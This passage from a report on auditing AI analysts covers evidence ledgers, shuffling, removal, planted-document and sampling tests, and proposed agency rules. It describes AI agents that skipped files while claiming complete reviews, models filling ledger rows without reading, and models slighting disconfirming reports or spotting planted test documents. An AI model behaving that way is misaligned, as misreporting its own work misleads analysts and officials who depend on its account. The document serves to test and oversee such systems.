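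One proposed measure, contradiction transparency, is the number of conflicts a report discloses divided by the number that exist among its sources. In the proposal's worked example, which is an illustration and not an experiment, a report that hides both conflicts in its evidence scores 0, and one that discloses both scores 1.

This measure needs some changes to suit an intelligence file. It counts only conflicts among sources the system retrieved, so an agent that never found the shipyard schedule could still get a perfect score. A ledger solves this problem because it covers the whole file. The formal definition also counts pairs of sources that contradict each other, but the clerk's report and the shipyard schedule could both be true. Counting the documents that contradict a judgment in the draft would work better, and by that count the sample draft discloses neither of the two. Rasheed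 and colleagues also record strength only for links that support a claim. A ledger needs to record it for contradictions too, so the reviewer can read the strongest first.

### What the reading costs

Two thousand documents of 1,500 tokens each come to 3 million tokens. Suppose a strong commercial model has a list price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Reading the documents once costs $15. Repeating 300 tokens of instructions with each document adds $3, and writing a 200-token row for each adds $10, for a total of $28. Providers usually bill reasoning tokens as output, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning per document would raise the total to $78.

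Prices vary a lot between models, but a measured cost gives a similar figure. The single prompt that Fox and colleagues tested cost 4.6 cents per note with extended reasoning. At that rate, 2,000 documents would cost $92.

The reviewer's time probably costs more. If 5 percent of the documents contradict the conclusion and the draft didn't use them, she has 100 documents to check. They total about 112,000 words, which would take about seven and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. She can save time by grouping documents that share a source and by opening the full text only when the copied passage isn't enough to judge by.

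### How a ledger can fail

A model can fill in a row without reading the document, or after reading only its title. To catch this, software searches the document for the passage copied into the row, and if it isn't there, the model has to read the document again. Such failures may be common. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) reports that, across four language models, 1 to 30 percent of cited answers included a quotation that wasn't word for word. Scanning errors can also cause mismatches, so a person should look at any row that fails twice.

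An accurate quotation doesn't prove that the row is right. In the same study, most quotations were accurate, but they didn't reliably support the answers. A model might copy the line about the supply ships correctly and still mark it as favoring sailing. It might also copy the opening line of every document, so a reviewer should be suspicious if most of the passages come from the first few lines of their documents.

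Even an accurate row contains much less than its document. In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), models condensed logs of AI agents' actions into ledgers, and a model then used the ledgers to check whether the agents had followed a policy. For agents that operated computers, this check scored 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.90 for a check of the full logs. The ledgers left out evidence from files and command outputs. A reviewer therefore needs access to the documents as well as the ledger. She can't read every document marked "neither", but the statistical tests in the next section can help her estimate what those rows missed.

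The model's reasons for setting documents aside can also be biased. A reviewer can check this by comparing the reasons it gave for documents that confirm its conclusion with those it gave for documents that contradict it. If the model rejected 30 percent of the contradicting reports as unreliable but only 5 percent of the confirming ones, and the sources were similar, it probably applied a stricter standard to the contradicting reports.

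Some documents contradict a conclusion only when read together. One might state that the fleet can't leave coastal waters without a certain tanker, and another that the navy has sold that tanker. Read alone, both may look irrelevant. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in their files and spread the evidence for some of them over several files. Agents reported a defect 83 percent of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, but only 2 percent of the time when they had read part of it or none. In a ledger, a name that recurs in several rows marked "neither" is the warning sign. An extra column for ships, people and places makes such names easy to find, and the model can then read together the documents that share a name.

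If the analyst's question assumes its answer, the model may mark disconfirming documents as irrelevant. For example, if she asks "Which ships will take part in this month's voyage?", the model may mark the shipyard schedule as irrelevant because ships in dock won't take part. Every row could then have a genuine passage and a plausible reason, and the counts would still reconcile. The analyst should suspect this problem when a large file on an open question has hardly any contradicting rows. She can test for it by having the model reread a few hundred documents with the opposite question, "Which ships will stay in port?" If many rows change, she should reword the question neutrally and rebuild the whole ledger, which would cost less than $100 at the prices above.

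## Testing the model by reordering, removing, planting and sampling documents

A ledger records a model's account of how it used each document. To find out which documents affected the result, a reviewer has to change the file and run the model again. She can shuffle the documents, remove some, or add some of her own. She can also read a random sample of the documents the model didn't use, which doesn't require another run.

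### Shuffling the file

An order test compares two sets of ten runs. In the first set, the model assesses the file with the documents in the same order each time. In the second, software reshuffles the documents before each run. Everything else stays the same. If the model's probabilities vary more in the shuffled runs, the order is affecting the answer.

Suppose the question is whether the fleet will sail, and the runs give these percentages.

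| Runs | Probability of sailing | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | 70, 71, 72, 72, 73, 73, 74, 74, 75, 76 | 73 | 1.8 |
| Shuffled | 52, 58, 63, 67, 70, 72, 75, 78, 81, 84 | 70 | 10.2 |

All the same-order runs produce "likely". The shuffled runs produce "roughly even chance" once, "likely" seven times and "very likely" twice, so the order of the documents can change what the official reads. With ten runs of each kind, chance is an unlikely explanation for the wider spread only if the standard deviation of the shuffled runs is at least about twice that of the same-order runs.

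The same-order runs are necessary because a model can answer identical requests differently. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reordered the answer options in three sets of classification questions. On average, this moved 6 to 17 percent of one model's probability from some options to others, while repeating the request unchanged moved 2 to 4 percent. Without the repeats, a reviewer would have attributed all of the movement to the order, when about a quarter of it could have been ordinary variation.

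She should compare the conclusions as well as the probabilities. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) gave models medical evidence step by step and changed the order of the earlier steps. Between 29 and 53 percent of final diagnoses changed, depending on the model, though some models stopped early and saw less of the evidence. When models received the same evidence in both orders, most gave nearly the same probabilities, but their diagnoses still differed in 6 to 21 percent of those comparisons.

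Random shuffles almost never put all the confirming documents first, so the reviewer can use the ledger's labels to add that order and its reverse. To test a search agent, the reviewer has to rerun the whole search, because early results affect later queries. In one test by Xiao and colleagues, pairs of runs began with the same query but received differently ranked results. By the fourth round, 64 percent of the pairs had different queries.

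If the order matters, partial shuffles can help to explain why. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 answer options. Shuffling only the three leading options changed 14.0 percent of one model's answers, and shuffling only the options it had practically ruled out changed 15.3 percent. The effect may differ for documents, but a reviewer can check by shuffling only those that the ledger marks "neither". If the probability changes, irrelevant material is affecting the judgment.

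A stable answer can still be wrong, because a model may miss the same disconfirming reports in every order. One of the six methods that Xiao and colleagues compared gave every question the same estimate, so reordering never changed its answers, but it had the largest error.

### Removing documents

A removal test measures how much the probability changes when a document is removed. The reviewer runs the model ten times on the full file and ten times without the document, then compares the average probabilities. She uses the likelihood ratio in the ledger to work out how large the change should be.

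The shipyard schedule in the sample ledger has a ratio of 1/3, so if the model had used it fully, removing it would triple the odds of sailing. Suppose the model puts the probability of sailing at 73 percent with the schedule in the file and 75 percent without it. Removing the schedule then raises the odds only from 2.7 to 3, or by a factor of 1.11. On the logarithmic scale, the model's use of the schedule is ln 1.11 / ln 3, or about 0.1, which means the schedule had about a tenth of the effect it should have had.

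Such small changes are easy to confuse with noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so a 2-point change between them could easily be chance. Comparing averages of ten runs each reduces the standard error of the difference to about 0.8 points, which makes a 2-point change just about detectable.

Removing a document also shortens the file and moves later documents up. The reviewer can control for this by removing an irrelevant document of the same length and checking that the probability hardly changes. If a retrieval system supplies the top 20 documents, the one ranked 21st replaces any that is removed, so the measured change reflects both the removal and the replacement.

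Testing every document this way is expensive. A file of 600 reports, or 600,000 tokens, costs $3 to read at the earlier price of $5 per million tokens. Removing each report once would cost about $1,800, and ten runs per report would cost about $18,000. Removing reports in groups is much cheaper. If a model uses all 20 confirming reports in the 30-report file and seven of the ten disconfirming ones, removing each group in turn reveals both use rates.

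| File | Probability of attack | Log-odds | Shift | Shift if fully used | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 reports | 79% | 1.34 | – | – | – |
| Without the ten disconfirming reports | 99% | 4.46 | 3.12 | 4.46 | 70% |
| Without the 20 confirming reports | 4% | −3.12 | 4.46 | 4.46 | 100% |

The test is less precise when probabilities are close to 0 or 100 percent. If the model answers 98 percent when it should answer 99, the estimated use falls by 16 points. Removing half of each group keeps the probabilities closer to 50 percent. The estimates also depend on the ledger being correct. If a document's ratio is wrong, the expected shift will be wrong too, and if a disconfirming document is marked "neither", it will be left out of the group.

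### Why copies hide influence

Removing one document may not change the model's answer, because another document contains the same fact. Yuan, Yao and colleagues measured this in *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), using questions about long reports, filings and papers. They collected questions that a model answered correctly and whose key fact appeared in more than one place. They then covered the place that the benchmark listed as the source, and afterward covered every place where they knew the fact appeared.

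| Model | Answers still correct with one place covered | With every known place covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% |

For 41 to 56 percent of the correct answers, covering one place where the fact appeared had no effect, but covering all of them made the answer wrong. A reviewer who covered only one place would have concluded that the fact didn't matter. The exact rates are uncertain because each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, and two of the models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, failed a check that the covering worked as intended. Still, the effect appeared in all four models and was much larger than the effect of covering random lines.

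According to Yuan and colleagues, removing one passage shows whether the model's answer needs that passage, and removing every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model read. Reviewers usually need to know whether an assessment depends on the fact, so they should remove together all the documents that the ledger traces to one source.

She should also look for copies that the ledger missed, including ones in another format. In one of their samples, about half of the questions with copies had the copy in a different format, typically a sentence that restated a value from a chart. The equivalent in an intelligence file would be a cable that describes a satellite image. Searching for the same names and figures found 88 percent of the pages with copies, but three-quarters of the hits were false. Having a model check each hit raised the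 share that were correct, but the search then found only about half of the pages with copies. For the most important facts, a person will probably have to check the hits.

### Estimating influence from random deletions

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input affected the output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential method that needs far fewer runs than removing one source at a time, because each run removes many sources at once.

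1. Divide the input into sources, such as sentences or documents.
2. Remove a random selection of them, keeping each with a probability of one half, and measure how probable the model's original answer still is. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the weights that best predict these probabilities from which sources were present.

The prediction in step 3 is a simple sum:

log-odds of the original answer ≈ *b* + *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

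Here *vᵢ* is 1 if source *i* is present and 0 if it isn't, *aᵢ* is that source's estimated influence, and *b* is a constant. The fitting procedure pushes small values of *aᵢ* to zero, on the assumption that only a few sources matter for each statement. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 random deletions for an input of 98 sentences.

Removing documents one at a time also misjudges reports that duplicate each other. Suppose two reports make the same point, and the log-odds are 2 if at least one of them is present and 0 if neither is. Removing either report alone changes nothing, so this simpler method gives both an influence of 0. With random deletions, the average log-odds are 2 when the first report is present and 1 when it is absent, because the second report is present half of the time. Each report then gets a weight of 1, and the two weights add up to the reports'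 combined effect of 2.

With more copies, the weights add up to less than the true figure. With five copies, removing one matters only when the other four are also missing, which happens in one run out of 16. Each copy therefore gets a weight of 2/16, or 0.125, and all five together get 0.625 instead of 2. The fitting procedure may shrink weights that small to zero. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on their questions, the listed source scored only about a third as high when the fact had copies as when it had none.

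Shapley values, another way to divide credit, avoid this shortfall. They average a document's effect over every possible order of adding the documents, so five copies would each get exactly a fifth. But calculating them exactly requires running the model on every combination of documents, which takes 1,024 runs for ten documents and over a billion for 30. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls the exact calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents, and adds that assuming documents retrieved for one query are independent is unrealistic, because their content tends to overlap.

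Some attribution methods did poorly in a newer comparison, *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026). It tested whether ten methods could tell if a claim came from the retrieved passages or from the model's memory. Each method's score is how often it ranked a claim from memory as more suspect than a claim from the passages, so guessing would score 0.5. ContextCite scored 0.507 on the only model it was tested on. Removing passages one at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model. The best methods, which compared the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without the passages, averaged 0.79.

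ContextCite was built for a slightly different task, since a passage can contribute to an answer that the model also knows from memory. But the result shows that a small removal effect can hide the fact that a model followed a passage. Removing the passage takes away support for an answer without supplying a different one, so a model that already has the answer in memory will repeat it. Even the best methods mostly detected what the model already knew. One model had followed the passages for 87 percent of the claims it could also make without any passages.

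Most of these methods also need the probability the model assigns to each word, which is often unavailable for leading commercial models. An analyst can instead apply the same idea to the probability that the model states in its assessment. Deleting whole lines of evidence at random, rather than single documents, requires fewer runs and reduces the problem with copies.

### Planting documents

Abbas and colleagues tested where the claims came from by changing a fact in the passages, usually a date, and asking the question again. A model that gave the new date had used the passages, and one that gave the original date had relied on memory. Between 1 and 16 percent of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. The four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of those claims, so checking for missing citations would have missed most of them.

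A planted-document test checks whether the model's use of a document depends on which conclusion the document favors. The reviewer writes pairs of documents that match in source, length, format, language and strength but favor opposite conclusions. One version might say "both supply ships left the dock on 3 October", and the other "both supply ships will stay in the dock until March". She puts each version in the same place in a separate copy of the file, runs the model on every copy, and compares how often it uses each version.

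The reviewer has to decide in advance what counts as use. If a document has a ratio of 1/3 and the model's usual probability is 75 percent, full use would lower it to 50 percent. She might count the document as used if the log-odds move at least half as far as they should, here to a probability of 63 percent or lower. With the noise in the earlier example, one run per document would be enough to tell whether the model used it.

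Suppose the model uses all 20 confirming documents but only 17 of the 20 disconfirming ones. The use rate for the disconfirming documents is 85 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 64 to 95 percent. The interval for the confirming documents is about 84 to 100 percent, so the two intervals overlap.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a result arising by chance. If the model is equally likely to miss confirming and disconfirming documents, the three it missed are a random three of the 40. The chance that all three are disconfirming is 20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38, or 11.5 percent, and the chance that all three are confirming is the same. A split this uneven would occur 23 percent of the time (*p* = 0.23), so the result is not significant. If the model missed no confirming documents, it would have to miss five of the 20 disconfirming ones for *p* to fall below 0.05.

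Detecting a smaller gap takes many more documents. The table shows how many of each kind a test needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5 percent significance level. The last column gives the average result that the same gap produces in the 30-report file, where the right answer is 50 percent.

| Use rate, confirming | Use rate, disconfirming | Documents needed of each kind | Probability of attack in the 30-report file |
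|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | about 30 | 79% |
| 90% | 70% | about 60 | 71% |
| 90% | 80% | about 200 | 61% |

These figures use a standard approximation. Fisher's test is stricter and would need a little over 70 documents of each kind in the middle row. The last row is the most worrying because a gap of 10 points is enough to turn "roughly even chance" into "likely", but few agencies will write 400 documents to find it. A test with 20 pairs can reveal a badly slanted system, but a moderately slanted one could easily pass.

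Examining each missed document can be as useful as counting the misses, because the remedy depends on the stage at which the model lost the document. The search log shows whether the model received the document, the ledger shows whether the model recorded its content, the probability shows whether that content changed the model's judgment, and the draft shows whether the reader would learn of it.

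### Making planted documents realistic

A planted document can be too easy to find. If the question is whether the fleet will sail and the document contains the words "the fleet will not sail", even a poor search tool may return it. The reviewer should model her documents on real disconfirming reports, which often use different words from the question. The confirming and disconfirming versions should both concern something that the rest of the file doesn't cover. Otherwise the confirming version may repeat existing reports and so deserve less weight than the disconfirming one.

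Models can also detect planted errors. In 26 percent of its records, the largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested gave the false value, the true one, and an objection to the source. The smaller models rarely or never did this. Implausible changes were also less effective. One model answered from its training instead of using the false date 4.6 percent of the time when that date was two to five years off, but 16.3 percent of the time when it was 120 to 200 years off. Planted facts should therefore be plausible and concern things the model can't have learned in training.

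Editing a document can produce false results if the original fact is left elsewhere. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages but not their titles, so a passage about the 2016 Olympics might have the year 2029 while the title still had 2016. A model that took 2016 from the title then appeared to have answered from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates of answering from memory. In an intelligence file, the original fact might also remain in a subject line, a summary or a later cable that quotes the report.

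A simple check is to show an experienced colleague 20 documents, one of them planted, and ask her to pick out the planted one. If colleagues succeed much more often than the one time in 20 expected from guessing, a model may also be able to spot the planted documents and treat them differently.

The planted documents must never reach a live assessment. The test should run on a separate copy of the file, with its own search index and no access to the model's saved notes. Every planted document needs an identification number in a register, and the software that releases finished assessments should block any draft that cites a registered document. The reviewer should delete the copy afterward, along with any summaries the model wrote from it.

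The software in *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) computes a digital fingerprint of every document and compares it with an approved list before each run. The same check could stop a run in a live system if the file held any document that wasn't on the list.

### Sampling the unused documents

The last test comes from lawsuits, where lawyers may have to find the relevant documents among millions of emails. They often rank the documents with software, stop reading at some point, and then check a random sample of the rest. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant, and an elusion test estimates it from the sample.

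For an intelligence file, the reviewer samples from all the documents that had no effect on the assessment, including those the model never opened and those the ledger marks "neither". A person who hasn't seen the draft then reads the sample and records whether each document favors sailing, staying or neither.

If none of 300 sampled documents is disconfirming, the true share could still be as high as about 1 percent. At that share, a sample of 300 would contain no disconfirming documents about 5 percent of the time (0.99 to the 300th power). In a set of 5,000 unused documents, 1 percent would be 50 disconfirming documents. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes, with reading times that assume 750-word reports and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

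| Documents sampled, none disconfirming | Upper 95% bound | Disconfirming documents that 5,000 could still hold | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 150 | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | about 50 | 15 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 15 | 50 hours |

A sample with no disconfirming documents therefore rules out only large failures, but three missed reports were enough to slant the judgment in the 30-report example. If three of the 5,000 unused documents are disconfirming, a sample of 300 will contain none of them 83 percent of the time. The reviewer would have to read about 3,200 documents to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

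Lawyers have also been overconfident about samples. A sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, to within 2 percentage points. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules*, this led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399". *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated what such samples show about recall, the share of all relevant documents that a review finds. Suppose a model used 60 disconfirming documents, and a sample of 300 of the documents it didn't use contains no disconfirming ones. If that shows the model missed at most 50, its recall for disconfirming documents could be anywhere from 55 to 100 percent.

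Repeating the test until it succeeds makes it much weaker. Under a common rule in legal review called "accept on zero", lawyers end the review when a sample contains no relevant documents, and otherwise continue and sample again later. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns that this process tends to stop when a sample happens to look too good. If 1 percent of the unused documents are disconfirming, a single sample of 300 will wrongly pass 5 percent of the time. If the reviewer draws up to five samples and the work between them fixes nothing, the chance that one passes is 22 percent. The reviewer should decide on the number of samples beforehand and report every result.

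A sample that does contain disconfirming documents is more informative. If two of the 300 are disconfirming, the best estimate is that about 33 of the 5,000 are, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 120. The reviewer should compare this with the number of confirming documents in the same sample. If the sample has two disconfirming documents and 15 confirming ones, the model may only have stopped reading early, whereas six disconfirming documents and no confirming ones would suggest selective neglect.

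Another approach uses the overlap between separate searches to estimate how many documents they all missed. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) adapts a method for estimating the size of a population. The basic formula is the square of the number of documents found exactly once, divided by twice the number found exactly twice. If several independent searches found 12 disconfirming documents once and nine twice, the estimate is that about 144 / 18 = 8 remain. The method did well in simulations of legal review, but it tends to underestimate when some documents are much harder to find than others. Disconfirming reports that share no words with the question may be among the harder ones.

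### Tests on intelligence-style files

No published study seems to have compared how language models use matched confirming and disconfirming documents in an intelligence-style file. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) tests whether a system can answer 5,525 questions using 415 geopolitical and strategic intelligence reports, but it doesn't test whether the system neglects one side of an argument.

MA-Bench is closer. It tests mission analysis, the stage of military planning in which a staff reads the whole file and defines the problem. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents that include unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. Twenty models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, and another model graded them against 1,257 expert-written requirements.

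The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 percent of the requirements. About 60 percent of the failures were plain omissions, and fewer than 2 percent were incorrect or unsupported statements. The models met 58 percent of the requirements that a single document stated outright, 49 percent of those that combined several documents, and 33 percent of those that they had to infer. They also made about a quarter of the mistakes that the experts had listed, such as treating an attribution made with moderate confidence as confirmed.

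These results suggest that omission is the models' main weakness, even with a dozen documents. The word limit probably accounts for some of the omissions, and without human-written briefs, we can't tell whether a human staff would have done better. The results also don't show whether the omissions favored one conclusion, but a reviewer could test this by adding matched pairs of documents to the files on the ten crises and measuring the use rates directly.

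### What to run on a small budget

The tests detect losses at different points.

| Test | Points of loss it can detect | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | not read; not found, if the search runs again | documents that the model neglects in every order |
| Removing | not found, not read or not weighed, without showing which | facts that appear in several documents |
| Planting | all four, with the help of the logs and the draft | small differences in use rates |
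| Sampling | not found; relevant documents marked "neither" | a few important documents among thousands |

For a single assessment of a 600-report file, the order test is a good place to start because it needs no human judgment. Five same-order runs, five shuffled runs and the two extreme orders cost about $36. If the results vary a lot, the analyst should fix that first, for example with smaller batches or more reasoning, because the variation would hide the effects that the other tests measure.

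Next, she can remove the confirming and disconfirming groups in turn, running the model five times for each. She can compare the results with the earlier same-order runs, so this costs at most $30. Reading 100 of the unused documents comes third because it takes a person five hours. If the ledger shows that one disconfirming line of evidence should matter more than the rest, it is worth spending another $15 to test removing that line alone.

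Planting documents tests the system rather than a single assessment. With 60 pairs, the 120 runs would cost $360, but writing the documents at 20 minutes each would take 40 hours. An agency could run the test once before it adopts a system, then reuse the same documents whenever the model, the search tool or the standard prompt changes.

This order suits a system that reads the whole file. If the system retrieves only 20 passages out of thousands of documents, the search probably misses most of the disconfirming documents that get neglected, and removing documents that the model never received will change nothing. In that case, the reviewer should start by sampling the unused documents.

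## Turning the checks into requirements for an AI analyst

An analyst can run these checks on her own initiative, but an agency that relies on language models needs rules that apply to every assessment. US agencies already use models in analysis, and their published rules don't seem to require anyone to report which documents a model left out.

### Current use at the CIA

In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which draws on Politico, calls it "fully autonomous", but Defense One makes no such claim. None of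 the three articles gives the report's subject or the number of documents behind it, so outsiders can't tell whether it was an all-source assessment.

Ellis also expects the agency to build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms, within two years according to Semafor. They would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends. He said officers will manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He added that the co-worker "won't do the thinking for our analysts", and The Decoder reports that people will keep making the important decisions.

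But if the model built a draft from 20 of 600 reports, nothing in the draft would make the analyst think of the other 580. Comparing the draft with tradecraft standards wouldn't reveal them either.

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, is willing to accept some risk in exchange for speed. In a speech on 30 June, published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), he promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He also said that only people can decide which path to follow. Correcting course depends on noticing mistakes. Someone may discover an invented source by looking it up, but they usually won't notice a report the model didn't read, so the agency would have to check for unread reports.

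In *AI and expertise*, published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. Officials can't sit in on a foreign government's deliberations, so they leave the observing and interpreting to an intelligence service. When an analyst then has a model do the reading, the official depends on two delegations, and quite possibly neither the official nor the analyst has seen most of the file.

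### What the published rules require

The main public directive on AI in the intelligence agencies is ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under it, people remain accountable for any analysis they derive from AI. Agencies must periodically audit their AI systems, continually test them for unexpected changes in performance, and keep data traceable from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable". With some exceptions for security, they must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that analysts can follow Directives 203 and 206.

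A reviewer could cite the provisions on auditing and traceability when asking for a model's search log. But the directive's policy section doesn't require agencies to count the documents available to a model or explain what the model left out, and on analytic bias it refers back to Directive 203.

A trainer of open-source analysts told Federal News Network that ODNI's December 2024 citation standard for public and commercial data also covers all-source analysis. An ODNI adviser said in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that the standard lets analysts cite an AI system's inferences, judgments or scores, along with how the system reached them. Like endnotes, these citations cover only what went into the product.

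Other guidance may go further. *AI Ethics*, an intelligence community web page, lists interim guidance on acquiring and using foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), and agencies may have unpublished rules. The public list of ODNI directives includes none on AI after Directive 505. However, that directive builds on a presidential memorandum of October 2024, and President Trump sent national security agencies a new AI memo in 2026 that may have changed their obligations. The new memo didn't directly settle how much human involvement the use of AI requires, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

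Practice at the CIA seems unsettled too. Analysts there are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI output, Ellis said, according to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The article lists four open questions, including how to source and validate AI-assisted analysis and how much confidence to place in it. None mentions documents the AI left out, though validation, broadly defined, would include checking for them.

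### Why "consider all sources" isn't enough

A reviewer who has only the text of an assessment can't tell whether the model followed an instruction to consider all sources. Suppose three systems each receive a file of 600 reports. One opens 20 of them, another reads all 600 but discounts the contrary reports because they are outnumbered, and the third gives every report its due weight. All three can write "This assessment considered all available sources". That statement is weak evidence, since agents that skipped files in the earlier tests usually claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

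"Consider" is also too vague to enforce. A manager might argue that the system that discounted the contrary reports had considered them, and a reviewer might disagree, with no evidence to settle the matter. A better rule specifies an action and the record that would show if the system failed to take it.

### A requirement that a system can fail

The following draft is an illustration. No agency has adopted it, and the numbers are only starting points.

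1. For every assessment, the software's log must show how many documents were available and how many the system found, read, judged contradictory and cited. The model's own statements don't count.
2. For every contradictory document that the assessment doesn't use, the record must give a reason that concerns the document or its source. A person must read the document and accept or reject the reason.
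3. In a test with 60 planted disconfirming documents, the system must use at least 48, or 80 percent. The agency must repeat the test whenever the model, the search tool or the standard prompt changes, and must report the use rate for matching confirming documents alongside.
4. If reordering the documents moves the judgment into a different probability band, a person must settle the judgment before release.

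Here a document counts as available if the system had permission to open it for the question, as found if the search returned it or the software loaded it, and as read if its text entered the context window and stayed there. The record for one assessment might look like this.

| Stage | All documents | Contradictory documents |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 2,000 | unknown |
| Found | 1,985 | unknown |
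| Read | 1,960 | 60 |
| Used in the judgment | 150 | 20 |
| Cited | 30 | 2 |

The reviewer can now ask specific questions. Someone has to find out why the system didn't read 25 of the documents it found, and a person has to check the reasons for setting aside 40 contradictory ones. Another 18 contradictory documents influenced the judgment but aren't cited in an endnote. They may only repeat the two contradictory documents that are cited, or the model may have left them out when it wrote the text.

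These counts belong in the working papers, but one sentence about them could go into the source summary statement, where ODNI already wants analysts to say which sources conflict. Directive 206 could also guide how long to keep the record. It normally requires agencies to preserve cited material that may disappear, such as a chat session, for at least a year.

The pass mark of 48 separates good systems from poor ones fairly well. A system that uses 90 percent of disconfirming documents in the long run would pass more than 99 percent of the time, and one that uses 70 percent would pass about 6 percent of the time. A system at 80 percent would pass a little more than half the time, so a narrow pass is only weak evidence that a system is good.

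A system can meet a minimum use rate for disconfirming documents and still be slanted toward confirming ones. If it used 80 percent of the disconfirming documents and all the confirming ones, its judgments on the earlier 30-report file would center on 71 percent instead of 50. The draft therefore also includes the use rate for confirming documents. An agency could reject any system with a statistically significant gap between the two rates, although a test with 60 documents of each kind will often miss a gap of 10 percentage points.

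The referral rule needs some adjustment because it would trigger too often when estimates fall near the edge of a band. Suppose a model's estimates average 79 percent with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the order of the documents has no effect. Each run has a 29 percent chance of landing above 80 percent, where "likely" becomes "very likely", so there is an 82 percent chance that at least one of five runs will. Analysts who received referrals that often would soon ignore them. The agency could require a referral only when the shuffled runs also vary clearly more than the same-order runs. It should also require one for large shifts within a band, such as from 57 to 78 percent, which the draft rule would miss.

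### The Multisource AI Scorecard Table

*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) turns Directive 203's nine tradecraft standards into a checklist for AI systems. Its authors worked for the Air Force, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Intelligence Agency. They started from a form that Homeland Security uses to grade human analysis, and gave each standard a scale from 0 ("poor") to 3 ("excellent").

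Blasch and colleagues tried the table on three existing tools, though they describe the results as notional. WATCHMAN, which searches and links documents collected over several years, scored 3 for sourcing, partly because it draws on more than 30 sources, including manuals, social media and emails. It also scored 3 for analysis of alternatives because it lists its top 20 assessments. A tool that matches chat messages to moving objects in video scored 0 for alternatives, but the researchers considered it good enough for real-time work, where there is little time to weigh options.

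No row of the table covers whether a system used the documents available to it, because Blasch and colleagues built the table on the directive's nine tradecraft standards, and the all-sources rule is one of the five general standards. The closest row is the one on distinguishing evidence from judgment, where a system can help its score by stating how many reports a summary draws on and linking to them. But a reader told that a summary draws on 20 reports still doesn't know whether the file held 25 or 2,000. A system that wrote a clear, well-sourced assessment from 20 agreeing reports could do well on nearly every row, though it might lose points for offering no alternatives.

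The table is broader than the draft requirement because it also covers whether an assessment is logical, relevant to its reader and consistent with earlier judgments. Adding a tenth row to the table for use of the file would combine the two.

| Score | Use of the file |
|---|---|
| 0 (poor) | The system keeps no record of which documents it read |
| 1 (fair) | A software log counts the documents available, found, read and cited |
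| 2 (good) | The record also gives a reason for each contradictory document set aside |
| 3 (excellent) | The system has also passed tests with planted and reordered documents |

Blasch and colleagues let users decide what score is good enough, and they expect greater transparency to add development time and perhaps slow systems down. An agency might require only a 1 in the new row for a chat-matching tool but a 3 for all-source assessments.

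### Cost and delay

The main burden is human time. In the earlier estimates, a ledger for 2,000 documents cost less than $100, while reading 100 contradictory documents took seven and a half hours. Ratcliffe has complained of a CIA culture that "too often emphasized process over speed", and opponents could easily make the same complaint about a new review.

An analyst can do some of the reading while waiting for other agencies' comments, source validation or approval. According to The Cipher Brief, these may still take hours or days when a machine delivers its findings in seconds. The planted-document test evaluates a system, so it doesn't delay individual assessments. The 40 hours of writing it requires would fit easily within the six months in which the CIA aims to complete most technology purchases.

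Under Directive 206, an agency can send out an urgent product without its full sourcing if it reissues the product with the sourcing within 30 days. A completeness rule could have a similar exception that postpones the human review in a real emergency. The counts should still accompany the first version, because they need no human time and because a correction 30 days later is no use to an official who had to know whether the fleet would sail this month.

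### Documents the model may not open

A model can read every document it has permission to open and still miss the decisive one, if that document is in a compartment it cannot access. The count of documents read would then show 2,000 out of 2,000, which makes the assessment look more complete than it is.

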